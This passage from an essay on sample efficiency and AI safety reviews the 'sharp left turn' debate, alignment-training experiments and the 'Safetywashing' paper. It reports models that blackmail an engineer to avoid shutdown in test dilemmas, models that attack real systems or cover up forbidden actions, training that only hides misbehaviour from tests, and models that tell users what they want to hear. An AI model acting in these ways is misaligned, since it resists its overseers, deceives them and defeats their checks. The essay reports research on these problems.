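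The argument is weaker because it relies heavily on a single case, evolution. Evolution couldn't look ahead, inspect a brain or change its methods after a bad result, but developers can. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but doesn't think current proposals make good use of it.

Another objection is that progress may be gradual. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate by Steven Byrnes, expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing from its training. The commenter makes an exception for AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Someone objected in reply that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

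Smooth progress is a good reason for confidence as long as learning methods stay roughly the same. A much more sample-efficient method could break the pattern, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would have much the same effect as suddenly having ten times as much data. Byrnes has argued in other essays that this is the main danger. He expects someone eventually to build an AI that learns as the human brain does, from far less data than a language model needs. Such a system might look unimpressive until its designers got the learning algorithm right, then quickly become extremely capable on modest hardware. This is the clearest case for treating sample efficiency as a danger in itself, but no such system exists yet, so there is little evidence either way.

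In his review, Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that good behaviour generalises further than capabilities. A common argument for this is that judging an action is usually easier than carrying it out. A model that can design a new virus can presumably also predict that people would object. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people check and correct an AI as it learns, its good behaviour is more likely to generalise as far as its capabilities than if it learns on its own. He is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

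Models have become much more capable since Soares wrote his essay in 2022. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in late 2025 that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* gives a 20–30% chance, as a guess, that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Neither essay reports that the turn Soares describes has happened, but they don't rule it out.

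### Can a model learn good behaviour from few samples?

If a model can learn bad behaviour from narrow data and generalise it widely, perhaps it can do the same with good behaviour. Sample efficiency would then help it learn both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrongdoing in three of these tests after training on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

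| Additional training data | Amount of data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model makes the right choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

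In the conversations in the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model has to act. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test results but not separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Quick improvement on a test can therefore be a bad sign if the training examples resemble the test.

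The researchers also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Together, the stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

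OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar approach. Researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference.

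The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Differences in later training may also have affected the results. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour, which could have strengthened what its model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training may have had no such effect.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations, because Kutasov and colleagues found both kinds of result. Plain examples of good behaviour barely helped, while examples with good reasons helped a lot. The better methods clearly haven't solved the problem, since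 by December 2026 Anthropic had been using them in its main models for about a year, and Lindsey could still point to models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

It is also hard to tell in advance which data will work. Preparing the advice conversations took six steps, and in the last one a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, conversations on the same dilemmas had almost no benefit, and the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%. *Returning to ARC* describes the available tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude, and this result illustrates that well.

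Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A few million tokens of good advice may not outweigh a reward that keeps reinforcing the opposite behaviour. Models can learn good behaviour from relatively few samples, but so far only when people have found the right samples and the rest of the training doesn't work against them.

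### When is a capability also a safety measure?

Even if faster learning reduces accidents, calling it a safety property could mislead people. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety. It examines how many safety tests mainly measure how capable a model is.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results in standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between the models, about 71%. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on various safety tests, where a higher result always means safer. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are the same and −100% if they are reversed.

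| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (not repeating common misconceptions) | 81% |
| Calibration error (knowing how often it is right) | 20% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

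For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing, have a correlation of about 82%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA add little to an ordinary capability test. About half of the safety tests had this problem. The results also weaken the hope that being able to judge what is right will make a model behave well. More capable models scored higher on ethics tests but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

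Sample efficiency would almost certainly fail this test, because it is by definition a measure of capability. One of Ren and colleagues' examples of what can go wrong is the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty. It adds how far the model's confidence is from its real success rate to how uncertain its answers are to begin with. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both judge their uncertainty perfectly, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. The first appears to judge its uncertainty better only because it is right more often.

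The total harm in training, N·h, similarly mixes the amount of training with the harm per interaction. A laboratory that halves the number of training steps can report half as many collisions without making the robot more careful. If it then trains the robot on a task that needs twice as many steps, the number of collisions returns to its original level. Ren and colleagues recommend measures that remove the effect of capability. For a robot, that could mean reporting harm per interaction as well as the total, or comparing methods after the same amount of training, as in the SEVI experiment.

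But fewer collisions are still a benefit. Someone who works next to a robot cares how often it hits people, not whether better learning or better safeguards reduced the collisions. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They object that the same systems can do more harm in the wrong hands, so a fall in accidents doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. For example, a robot that can learn to insert a plug in eight minutes might learn to pick a lock almost as quickly.

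They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as AI becomes more capable. Robot time is expensive, so companies will try to make learning more sample-efficient whether or not anyone calls it safety work. Companies have much less commercial reason to find out what a fast learner can do outside the tasks it trained on.
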